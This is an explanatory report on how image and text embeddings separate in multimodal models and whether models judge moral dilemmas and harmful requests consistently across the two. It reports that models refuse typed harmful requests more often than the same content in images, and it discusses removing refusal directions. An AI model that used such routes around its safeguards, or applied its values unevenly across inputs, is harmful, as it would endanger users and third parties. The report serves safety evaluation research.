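# How image and text embedding geometry affects whether multimodal models apply their values consistently

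## How do multimodal models represent images and text, and what would consistent values mean?

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in more than one kind of data. This report covers models that work with images and text, such as a chat assistant that can discuss a photograph or a search tool that finds pictures matching a typed phrase. These models turn both pictures and sentences into long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space. Pictures and sentences are usually in separate parts of that space even when they mean the same thing, and researchers call this separation the modality gap.

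These models may also refuse a dangerous request when it is typed but comply when the same words appear in an image. The gap between image and text embeddings might explain this inconsistency. Measuring the embeddings is enough to establish that the gap exists, and comparing many models or inputs can show whether a wider gap goes with less consistent behaviour. Showing that the gap causes the inconsistency requires changing the gap while holding everything else fixed, then checking whether behaviour changes too.

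### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents an input inside a neural network. It may have hundreds or thousands of entries. Training arranges these vectors so that their positions reflect meaning. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual example, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Roughly the same step therefore turns each male word into its female counterpart. Such regularities exist but don't always hold. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies like this and under 30% on a larger one.

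To say how alike two embeddings are, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity between u and (−4, 3) is 0 because they are at a right angle. The similarity between u and (6, 8) is 1 because (6, 8) is u at double length, and the measure ignores length. The lowest possible value is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions.

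A cosine similarity of 0.3 looks slight in two dimensions but may not be in 512, where two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine typically within about 0.05 of zero. The sensible baseline is the similarity of unrelated inputs in the same model, which can be well above zero.

### Two designs, and a third on the way

A contrastive encoder compares an image with a text. The best-known one is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, each ending in a projection into a shared space. It was trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the system computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Training then raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers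 that of the N² − N mismatched pairs.

CLIP scores how similar a picture is to a text and cannot reply in words. To classify a picture, a user writes candidate descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a plane", and picks the one with the highest score. To judge whether a picture is harmful, the user has to do the same with descriptions of harmful and harmless things.

A vision-language model does answer in words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built an influential early example, LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. An image X first goes through an image encoder g, which they took from CLIP, and comes out as a grid of feature vectors, Z = g(X). An adapter, in this case a single matrix W that they fitted on captioned images, then converts these features:

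H = W · Z

The vectors in H have as many entries as the language model's word embeddings, so they can be placed in the input sequence alongside the words of the question. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. However, an image vector can have the right number of entries without resembling the embedding of any word.

Embedding geometry affects behaviour more directly in contrastive encoders than in vision-language models. A contrastive encoder outputs the cosine similarity, so changing the angle between an image vector and a text vector changes the output. In a vision-language model, image vectors may pass through dozens of layers before the model produces a reply. A gap between image and text vectors at the input could disappear in those layers, or persist without affecting the reply.

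An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, sort models by how deeply they combine images and text. Late fusion joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model, as LLaVA does. Mid-fusion keeps the encoders but feeds their output into a jointly trained network. In early fusion, one network handles image patches and words in a common space from the outset. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards including images from the start of training. However, *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) explains that its model uses a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model because they need less compute and data.

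A model described as "natively multimodal" may therefore still have a separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) applies the label to a family of models, all but one of which have a separate image encoder whose weights stay frozen during pre-training. The exception, the 12-billion-parameter model, cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and maps each into the language model's space with one large matrix multiplication. An and colleagues still consider designs with a vision encoder the dominant approach to image understanding. Findings about encoders and adapters thus remain relevant to current systems, but they may not apply to a model without an encoder.

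### Reading and changing hidden states

A language model of this type processes its input in layers. At every layer it holds one vector for each token, including the tokens that stand for parts of an image, and this vector is the hidden state. Each layer adds to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

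Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately.

Researchers often look for a concept in these vectors by taking a difference of means. They run the model on many requests that it refuses and many that it accepts, average the hidden states of each group at a chosen layer, and subtract:

r = mean(h | refused) − mean(h | accepted)

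The result is a refusal direction, r. The dot product of a new hidden state h with this direction, h · r, measures how far that state lies towards the refused side. Applying the same method to harmful and harmless inputs gives a harm direction. The two directions can differ, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

The modality offset is the mean image vector minus the mean text vector. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used it to measure the gap between image and text embeddings in CLIP. A toy example shows why an offset could matter for values. Suppose refused requests average (5, 1) and accepted ones average (1, 1), so the refusal direction r, the difference between them, is (4, 0). If turning any text into an image added (−2, 3), every image would lie two units further toward the accepted side than the equivalent text. An offset of (0, 3)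 would still leave a visible gap on a plot, but it would not change any input's position along r.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. It computes a weighted sum of the entries:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where g turns the sum into a prediction, such as a probability that the input is harmful. If it does well on examples it was not trained on, the property is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels for comparison, because a flexible enough classifier can score well on labels that mean nothing.

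A probe's results also depend on how the researcher frames the property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move records from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. Other concepts do not lie along a single line, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Failing to find a harm direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no representation of harm.

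Steering means changing hidden states while the model runs. One adds a vector v with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Removing a direction means subtracting the part of h that lies along it. The best-known case is refusal, where intervening along the refusal direction can strongly change how often a model declines requests.

### What a probe leaves open

A probe shows what information can be read from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property of interest.

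In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with the evidence as sound and once as an image. They trained a probe on the models' hidden states to detect whether the two answers would differ. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.72, where chance is 0.5. They then reduced what the probe relied on to two directions and pushed the hidden states along them. This hardly changed the answers, and had no more effect than pushing in random directions. Pushing along the directions that encode the chosen answer changed 83 to 100% of predictions at the highest strength. So the hidden states contained information that helped predict disagreement, but the directions the probe relied on had little or no effect on the answers. Cho and Park acknowledge that the probe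 may partly be detecting how hard or ambiguous a question is.

Hidden states can also influence a model's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states for the objects influenced the model's count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same positions, but those positions no longer had any influence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) breaks a true/false probe for language models into smaller features and finds that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive behaviour.

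Steering is better evidence because it intervenes on the model's activations, but a vector that works on one set of inputs can fail on another, and it can disturb several features at once. If adding a vector makes a model refuse harmful images it used to accept, that direction influences refusal. The original failure may still have had a different cause, such as an image encoder that never picked up the harmful detail.

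### When values count as consistent

Talk of a model's values need not imply that it has convictions. For the purpose of testing, its values are the pattern in what it approves, refuses and gives priority to. A model applies them consistently across modalities if the same content, presented in another modality, gets the same treatment. Depending on the test, the treatment may be:

- A verdict. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) has models label behaviour as "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", then alters the input in ways that leave the moral scenario intact. Any change of label counts as instability.
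- A refusal. The model receives a dangerous request as typed text and as a picture of that text, and should decline both or neither.
- A trade-off. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds dilemmas such as a choice between the lives of two groups, with three two-way variables that can change independently, which makes eight versions of each. Here consistency means that the same considerations tip the choice in both modalities.

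van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) turned the general idea into a score in *Same Content, Different Answers*. They posed each question as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of both, and counted the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all three times. The comparison has to go item by item, as one of their results makes plain. On a set of algebra problems, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, solved 48.0% as text and 48.7% as images, which looks like near-perfect parity. Yet it gave the same answer in all three forms on only 24.7% of the problems. About half of the problems it solved as text, at the least, it must have failed in another form. Two equal refusal rates could hide the same thing.

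A model can also be consistent without having good values. A model that approves of cruelty in both text and images is consistent, and so is one that refuses every request. Safety studies often report an unsafe rate, the share of a model's responses to harmful requests that a judge labels harmful. If an intervention changes that rate from 10% for text and 40% for images to 40% for both, the model becomes more consistent but also more dangerous. An agreement score therefore needs to be reported alongside a measure of quality.

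A harder problem is that an image can change the right verdict. "He shoves the woman to the ground" sounds like an assault, but if a photograph shows a car about to hit her, he may be saving her. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rate how acceptable a written action is given an image, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the dataset records whether their judgement rested on the text, the image or both. Where the image matters, a model that gives the same verdict it would give from the text alone is ignoring evidence.

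A changed verdict therefore counts more against a model when the image and text versions match more closely. Pictures of printed words match best. The main risk with these is that the model misreads them, so van Sprang and colleagues had the model transcribe each image first and kept only the questions it transcribed without error. A drawn scene matches less closely because it has to specify details that a sentence can leave open, such as a person's age or expression. Photographs match even less closely, and they rarely show intent. For photographs, one needs to know whether people who see the picture and people who read the description reach the same verdict.

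## Do models judge the same moral situation differently when it is shown instead of described?

Models often judge a moral situation differently when it is shown instead of described, but the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the test. Researchers have mostly compared answers without measuring how far apart the image and text vectors are, so their results don't show what role the modality gap plays.

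### One dilemma in three forms

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It introduced the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that generates moral dilemmas on demand. The program has 23 dilemmas, including the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill one group of people unless somebody diverts it towards another. For each dilemma, it writes a short description ending in a yes-or-no question, such as "Will you press the button?", and draws the scene in the style of a pixel-art video game. It also prints the whole description on the picture, so the image contains every fact in the text.

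The researchers generated 84,240 samples in three sets:

- 2,105 samples vary only the numbers, from ten lives lost for each one saved to ten saved for each one lost.
- 71,895 samples change one attribute at a time, such as a character's age, species or profession, while the competing groups stay equal in size.
- 10,240 samples are trolley problems in which the numbers and the characters' skin colour, gender and profession all vary together.

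They tested six models: LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. Each model had to answer with only "yes" or "no", under three conditions:

- Text: the model receives the written description.
- Caption: the model describes the picture and copies out the words printed on it. It then answers from its own description and transcript, without the picture.
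- Image: the model receives the picture with the words printed on it.

The caption condition helps separate the effect of a picture's extra detail from the effect of its format. A typical caption is about 430 tokens, far longer than the original description. A change in answers between text and caption is therefore probably due to the added material, while a change between caption and image is probably due to the visual input. The paper calls the difference between the caption and image answers a "modality gap", which need not involve any distance between embedding vectors.

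### The number of lives loses its influence

In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act in about 10% of cases when acting would sacrifice ten lives for each one saved, and in about 60% when it would save ten for each one lost. In image mode, it acted in 30 to 35% of cases regardless of the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. For most models, the caption results were close to the text results.

These figures give a clue to what went wrong. Suppose that images simply made the model flip a fraction f of its answers at random. An action rate of p would then become

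p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

To shrink a spread of 50 percentage points to 5, f would have to be 0.45, and the rates would run from 46% to 51%. LLaMA's actual rates were much lower, close to the midpoint of its text rates. This is roughly what we would expect if the model were as reluctant to act as before, on average, but the numbers no longer affected its decision.

The researchers also fitted a line to each model's answers to measure how steeply its action rate rose as the trade-off improved. For Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the slope was positive with text and captions but often close to zero with images. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than Qwen3-VL-8B, and the slope for Gemini-2.5-flash stayed high in all three conditions. All six models are older than the leading models of late 2026, and the results for Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini-2.5-flash are a reason not to assume that newer models behave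 like LLaMA.

LLaVA-v1.6-34B shows the largest change. It acted about 10% of the time with text and nearly 100% of the time with images, regardless of how many people would die. Its slope was near zero in every condition, so the images changed its default answer, not its sensitivity to consequences. The paper, however, presents this as the extreme case of a model that stops weighing consequences. In the published examples of these dilemmas, "yes" means acting, so a general tendency to say yes to questions about pictures would produce the same result. Rewording half of the questions so that "no" meant acting would show whether images make the model favor acting or just saying yes.

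### Self-interest and social preferences

With the larger set of samples, the researchers estimated how features of a dilemma affect the odds that a model acts. A negative estimate means the feature makes the model less likely to act. For example, an estimate of −0.42 multiplies the odds of acting by e^−0.42, or about 0.66, and an estimate of +0.46 multiplies them by about 1.58.

| Feature of the dilemma | Model | Text | Caption | Image |
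|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harming one person is the means of saving others | LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Harming one person is the means of saving others | GPT-4o-mini | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| The decision-maker gains from acting | LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

When it stood to benefit, LLaVA was slightly less willing to act with text but clearly more willing with images. The two Qwen models shifted similarly. Gemini barely changed, but it already had a stronger preference for personal gain than the other models.

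Images also weakened the models' preferences between groups of characters, shrinking nearly all of them towards zero. In text mode, the models strongly favoured humans over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals, and tended to favour women over men and the poor over the rich. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* treats the weakening as a collapse of values, which is fair when a model no longer prefers saving a child to saving a sheep. Becoming indifferent between rich and poor is also an inconsistency, but it is less clear that this makes a model worse.

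The trolley samples seem to contradict this finding, but they don't necessarily do so. The researchers trained a simpler, more transparent model to predict each system's answers, then measured each feature's contribution to the predictions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the characters' attributes accounted for 58% of the total with captions and 95% with images, while the contribution of the number of characters fell from about 22% to under 5%. The researchers conclude that images amplify demographic bias. But these percentages are shares of a fixed total, so the attributes' share would rise if the number of characters mattered less, even if the attributes had no more influence than before.

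### Could the models read the pictures?

To rule out bad answers caused by misread text, the researchers compared each model's transcript of the image with the original description and reported a similarity above 95% for every model. Their detailed results support this only for the samples that vary the number of lives, where all six models pass 95%. On the trolley samples, GPT-4o-mini reaches only 67% and LLaMA 84%, partly because refusals to transcribe count as failures. Misread text is therefore unlikely to explain the flattened curves, but it could have affected the trolley results for those two models.

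A model that can transcribe a picture perfectly may still make little use of the words when it has to read them and decide in a single step. In the caption condition, the model first writes everything down, following a prompt that explicitly asks it to describe the dilemma's consequences and moral conflict. The caption and image conditions therefore differ in written analysis as well as vision. The lack of written analysis can't fully explain the models' worse results on images, because they did well in text mode, which doesn't include any either.

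The experiment also lacks a fourth condition, with the words printed on a blank background. Without it, readers can't tell whether the drawn scene distracts the models, as the paper's title suggests, or whether the models give less weight to words presented as an image.

### Do pictures trigger intuition?

The paper explains its findings with dual-process theory, the idea that people have both fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. On this account, images activate "intuition-like pathways" in a model that override its more careful reasoning.

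The psychology the paper cites predicts the opposite of what the models did. In experiments by Greene and colleagues, intuition produced an emotional aversion to harming someone, and deliberation led people to accept one death to save several. Doing a memory task at the same time impaired people's utilitarian judgement but not their aversion to harm. A model that switched to intuition should therefore become less willing to sacrifice one person for others. Instead, LLaVA went from almost always refusing to almost always acting, and LLaMA lost its reluctance to use a victim as a means. The flattened curves fit a loss of deliberation, but they fit any other reason for ignoring the numbers equally well.

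With its adjustable safety filters switched off, Gemini rarely refused dilemmas in either format. On the samples that change one attribute at a time, it refused 1.06% of text dilemmas and 0.51% of image dilemmas, and on the trolley samples 0.55% and 0.06%. The paper also cites this drop, from what it calls a "high refusal rate" to near zero, as evidence that images bypass safety training. But refusals were so rare that the drop reveals little about how the model reached its other answers.

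Nobody has directly observed the proposed "intuitive pathway", so it is best read as an analogy for the models' behaviour. The researchers plotted hidden states from the two Qwen models with t-SNE, a method that reduces high-dimensional vectors to points on a plot. The points formed rough clusters according to which moral value the answer favoured, such as care or loyalty. But the clusters overlapped most in the caption condition, where behaviour stayed closest to the text results, so the plots don't match the change in the models' answers.

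### Some models do better with images

Images don't always make moral judgement worse. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned 1,160 everyday scenarios into computer-generated pictures with a speech bubble for the main character. Models had to say whether the behaviour was wrong, name the moral value it violated, and choose what the character ought to say. The study then repeated the test with written descriptions in place of the pictures.

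GPT-5 scored 0.771 with images and 0.728 with text, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-32B also scored about 0.03 higher with images. Three models in the middle of the ranking changed by about 0.01 or less. The four weakest scored lower with images, and mPLUG-Owl2, an older open model, fell from 0.681 with text to 0.476, where random guessing would give 0.381. It had scored as well as Gemini-2.5-Pro with text, so it mostly lacked the ability to apply its moral knowledge to images.

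As in van Sprang and colleagues' algebra test, though, matching averages can hide changed answers. DeepSeek-VL2-40B scored 0.522 with text and 0.520 with images. Yan and colleagues classify most of its errors with images as perceptual, meaning that it had answered the same items correctly in text. For the averages to match, it must also have answered about as many items correctly with images but incorrectly in text.

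*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found large changes in a more immersive setting. The test uses *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids who come into conflict with their human owners. In one scene, an android detective can get vital information by shooting another android. Twelve models faced this choice first as a short text and then as part of the game, with screenshots, dialogue and a memory of earlier events.

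Nine of the twelve models became significantly less willing to shoot. The significance threshold was a lenient p < 0.1, but all nine results also pass the usual 0.05. GPT-4.1 mini went from always shooting to never shooting, and OpenAI's o3 went from 87% to 0%. The other three models had chosen to shoot in under 4% of the text trials, so their rates could hardly fall further and their stability is little evidence of consistency.

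Both the dialogue and the images contributed to the shift. Li and colleagues tested seven of the models, adding the dialogue and the images to the text version separately. Each addition alone lowered the shooting rate in all seven. For o3, dialogue lowered it from 87% to 64%, and images lowered it to 40%. Dialogue had the larger effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, lowering its rate from 38% to 7%, while images lowered it to 26%. Mistral Small 3.1 shot less often with either addition alone, but with both, its rate rose from 29% to 53%. This is also a single dilemma, and people could reasonably disagree about whether sparing the android is the better choice. The benchmark scores shooting as the more obedient option and the one that better protects humans.

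### Harmful requests follow no single pattern

A request for help with a crime usually has an agreed right answer, unlike a dilemma. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested eight models with 363 pairs of harmful requests, one in text only and the other combining text with an image. Human annotators gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the responses were.

The table shows each model's unsafe rate and the estimated effect of switching from an image prompt to a text prompt. A positive effect means that text prompts were more likely to produce harm. The effect for GPT-4o is +2.10. For each other model, the effect is 2.10 plus that model's estimated interaction with prompt type. GPT-5's interaction is −2.15, so its effect is −0.05.

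| Model | Unsafe rate, image | Unsafe rate, text | Effect of text (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% | +2.10 |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% | +1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% | +0.09 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% | +0.16 |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% | +0.54 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% | −0.75 |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% | −0.07 |

The statistical fit did not fully converge, so the exact effects are uncertain, but their direction matches the raw rates for all eight models. Ford and colleagues write that text prompts were more dangerous for every older model, but their figures for Qwen VL Plus show the reverse, by 16 percentage points.

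Text and image prompts elicit unsafe responses from GPT-5 at nearly the same rate, whereas GPT-4o was far more vulnerable to text. GPT-5 is more consistent mainly because the unsafe rate for image prompts tripled. Claude models changed in a similar way. Different panels of annotators rated the two generations of models, so the size of the increase is less certain than the comparison between image and text within one model.

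The pairs also only partly test the effect of moving harmful content into an image. In 211 of the 363 image prompts, the harmful part was still in the typed text and the picture was harmless. Only 89 showed the request as printed words in the picture, and the other 63 paired a harmful picture with innocuous text. A model that handled harmful typed text well but harmful content in images badly could still look fairly consistent on this mixture.

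### Explanations that do not involve geometry

The modality gap might cause some of these results, but at least four more ordinary explanations each account for part of the evidence.

A model may judge an image differently from its description because it misses the detail that makes the scene wrong. In MM-MoralBench, larger models within a family made fewer of the errors that disappeared when a description replaced the picture, but errors that occurred in both formats hardly declined with size. This fits the idea that weak models lose points on images because they see poorly, and that better vision doesn't by itself improve moral judgement.

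However, the method probably overstates the role of perception, because it counts any item that a model gets right in text and wrong with an image as a visual error. A model that guesses on a two-option question will produce that pattern a quarter of the time, even if it perceives the image correctly. DeepSeek-VL2-40B, whose errors the method classified as mostly visual, also had the strongest preference for particular answer letters among the models for which Yan and colleagues report one.

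Errors in perception also can't easily explain the flattened curves in the Moral Dilemma Simulation, because the models could transcribe the numbers. They could be the cause only if the models read the numbers less accurately when they also had to make a decision.

Pictures usually add information, so models may be responding to the longer context instead of the format. The ABHBench results support this, since dialogue alone changed the answers of all seven models. In the Moral Dilemma Simulation, LLaMA's reluctance to use a victim as a means weakened by 0.48 between text and image, and 0.18 of that had already appeared with captions, when the final answer involved no vision. Captions account for 0.12 of the 0.63 change in LLaVA's response to personal gain. Longer context therefore explains a minority of these shifts. It explains even less of the lost sensitivity to numbers, because most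 models kept that sensitivity with captions.

Some of the verdicts that change when a situation is shown instead of described might have changed with any alteration to the input. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* tested 23 open models with five manipulations that left the moral situation unchanged, and on average 40.3% of verdicts flipped. Forcing the model's answer to begin with the wrong verdict flipped more than 60%, and having a user disagree up to five times flipped nearly as many. Adding a tick or a cross to the picture flipped about 12%.

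The researchers had another language model write false justifications for bad behaviour, such as an invented legal or cultural background. When they typed these into the prompt, 41 to 45% of verdicts flipped, depending on the moral domain. When they printed such justifications on the image, only 23 to 27% did. This lower rate may not reflect better judgement. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate fell from around 40% to under 5%, which the paper attributes to the model's weak visual perception.

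Instability on this scale makes it risky to attribute every changed answer to vision without knowing how often the same model changes its verdict when the text is merely reworded. The manipulations in this study don't provide that baseline, because most of them push the model toward a particular answer. But random instability wouldn't turn LLaVA from a model that nearly always says no into one that nearly always says yes, so that change needs a cause that pushes answers in one direction.

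Models can miss the harm when an image and a sentence are harmless separately but harmful together. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, built a test called MuPHI from 1,630 such cases and harmless counterparts. In one example, dollar bills come out of a machine above the words "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting. One model described the machine and the idiom correctly but treated them as unrelated and judged the combination harmless.

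Across six open models and three ways of prompting, at least 87.5% of the models' explanations described the image and the text adequately, but only 52 to 76% identified why the combination was harmful. When the researchers changed the words to make a harmful case harmless, or the reverse, the models gave the right answer to both versions at most 35% of the time.

All six models scored higher when asked to describe the image and the text separately before reaching a verdict, with an average gain of 17.5 points on a scale where guessing gives 50 and a perfect score is 100. Models in the Moral Dilemma Simulation also made better use of a picture's contents after writing them down. On a set of real internet memes, though, separate descriptions helped only three of the six. They also lowered the MuPHI score of GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, from 81.1 to 77.7. Saha and colleagues attribute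 the drop to GPT-5.5 not over-reporting harm in the first place. If so, part of the open models' improvement came from fewer false alarms, and may have had little to do with a better grasp of how image and text fit together.

A failure to combine image and text can't explain the Moral Dilemma Simulation results, because the printed words alone are enough to answer the question. It matters when the picture should change the verdict, and in those cases models usually give the picture too little weight. *MM-SCALE* tested this by having models rate several written actions for each image, then comparing pairs of actions under the same image that people had rated at least one point apart. Models ordered these pairs as people did 53 to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A single human rater agreed with two others 71.8% of the time. Strong commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude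 Opus 4.7, did not do much better than open ones.

The models did worst, with average accuracy close to chance, when comparing an action that people judged from the image alone with one that they judged from image and text together. The models' written explanations point to the same weakness. In 54 to 79% of cases where people had relied on the image, the model's explanation relied on the text or on nothing identifiable, even if it mentioned what the picture showed. These percentages are rough because the automated checker that classified the explanations agreed with human annotators only 71.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested the models' behaviour by replacing the image with a grey patch in cases where the explanation did seem to depend on it. The model's rating often stayed the same.

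## Why do images and text form separate clusters in contrastive encoders?

Contrastive training makes each image more similar to its own caption than to other captions. An encoder can achieve this while every image stays far from every caption, so training may do little to merge the two clusters. Researchers disagree about what pushes the clusters apart. The main candidates are the encoders' random starting weights, the training loss itself, and captions that leave out much of what an image shows. The experimental results best fit a combination of these causes.

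### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. In a batch of N pairs, let xᵢ be the vector of image i and yᵢ the vector of its caption, both with length 1, so that their dot product equals their cosine similarity. The loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of all N. CLIP averages this loss over the images, does the same for each caption against all the images, and takes the mean of the two.

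The temperature τ determines how much small differences in similarity count. CLIP starts with a temperature of 0.07 and adjusts it to 0.01 during training (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*). At 0.01, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability. At a temperature of 1, it would get only 1.1 times the probability.

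Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, split the loss into two terms:

Lᵢ = −(xᵢ · yᵢ) / τ + log Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ)

The first term of the contrastive loss pulls an image towards its own caption. The second pushes the image away from the captions in the batch, most strongly from those it resembles most. Neither term compares images with each other, so the loss doesn't directly spread the images out.

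The loss also depends only on differences between similarities. Subtracting 0.5 from every image-caption similarity would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss would stay the same.

### Measuring the gap between centroids

The usual measure of the gap is the length of the modality offset, which is the distance between the centroids, or averages, of the image and text vectors:

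gap = ‖ (1/N) Σ xᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ ‖

It can range from 0 to 2, and Liang and colleagues measured 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs. A small example shows how a gap can coexist with perfect matching:

| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Harmful image | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Harmless image | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Description of the harmful image | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |
| Description of the harmless image | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) |

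The first entry encodes harm and the third encodes modality. The centroids of the two modalities are (0, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0, −0.8), so they lie 1.6 apart. An image and its own description have a similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, while an image and the other description have a similarity of −0.36 − 0.64 = −1. Each image is therefore closer to its own description than to the other description. But the harmful image has a similarity of 0.28 to the harmless image, so it is closer to that image than to its own description.

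Whether this matters depends on how someone uses the vectors. A filter that checks which of the two descriptions fits an image better will make no mistakes, but one that blocks everything with a similarity above 0 to the harmful description will let the harmful image through and block the harmless text.

Training would do little to correct this. At a temperature of 0.01, the 0.72 difference in similarity between matched and mismatched pairs already makes the loss practically zero. Changing the sign of the third entry in both texts would bring the clusters together, with similarities of 1 for matched pairs and 0.28 for mismatched ones. The difference would still be 0.72, so the loss would be exactly the same.

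An even better arrangement would set the third entry to zero, using (1, 0, 0) for both harmful inputs and (−1, 0, 0) for both harmless ones. This would cut the loss from 0.40 to 0.13 at a temperature of 1, but would barely reduce it at 0.01.

The centroid distance can also mislead. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that it ignores which image belongs to which text, so it would be zero if the two clusters overlapped perfectly but every image lay on the wrong caption. It can also depend heavily on a few extreme entries, and it doesn't account for how much of the space a model uses. Their alternative, the relative modality gap, compares the average distance between matched pairs with the typical distances among images and among texts.

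Another option is to train a linear classifier to tell image vectors from text vectors. An accuracy of 50% on new examples means it can't separate them, and 100% means the two clusters don't overlap. This measure has the opposite weakness, because even a tiny gap can give a perfect score.

### Narrow cones before training

The earliest explanation, from Liang and colleagues in 2022, starts with the finding that, even before training, a deep network's output vectors all point in similar directions and so occupy a narrow cone. The average similarity between two outputs was 0.56 in a trained image network and 0.99 in one with random weights. The cone appeared even when the input was random noise.

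A network's non-linear steps cause most of this narrowing. One common step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (2, −1) and (1, 2), which are at right angles, into (2, 0) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.45. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU layer with random weights very probably increases the similarity of two vectors, unless they already point in nearly the same direction.

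The random weights also determine where the cone points. In one experiment, a network initialised 25 times produced 25 separate cones from the same inputs. CLIP's two encoders start with different weights, so their outputs start in different cones.

To test how much the starting cones matter, the researchers trained two CLIP models on captioned photographs at a temperature of 0.01. One started as usual, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04, but the gap grew to 0.75 during training. The starting cones therefore affected the size of the final gap, but training produced a large gap even when the starting gap was close to zero.

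The vectors from trained encoders still lie in a cone, and its width depends on the inputs. Restrepo and colleagues measured this width by the length of the average vector, which is near 0 when vectors are spread evenly in all directions and 1 when they are identical. For CLIP's image vectors, the length was between 0.65 and 0.86 on four general datasets and between 0.92 and 0.99 on four medical ones, such as chest X-rays. They attribute the difference to medical images being more alike.

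The variety of the inputs also affects the centroid distance. If two cones of equal width point 60° apart, the distance between their centroids equals the length of each centroid, which would be 0.7 for varied inputs and 0.95 for similar ones, even though the angle is the same. A set of very similar harmful images might therefore show a larger gap than a varied set of ordinary photographs, even if the encoder doesn't treat harm differently.

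### How the loss can create a gap

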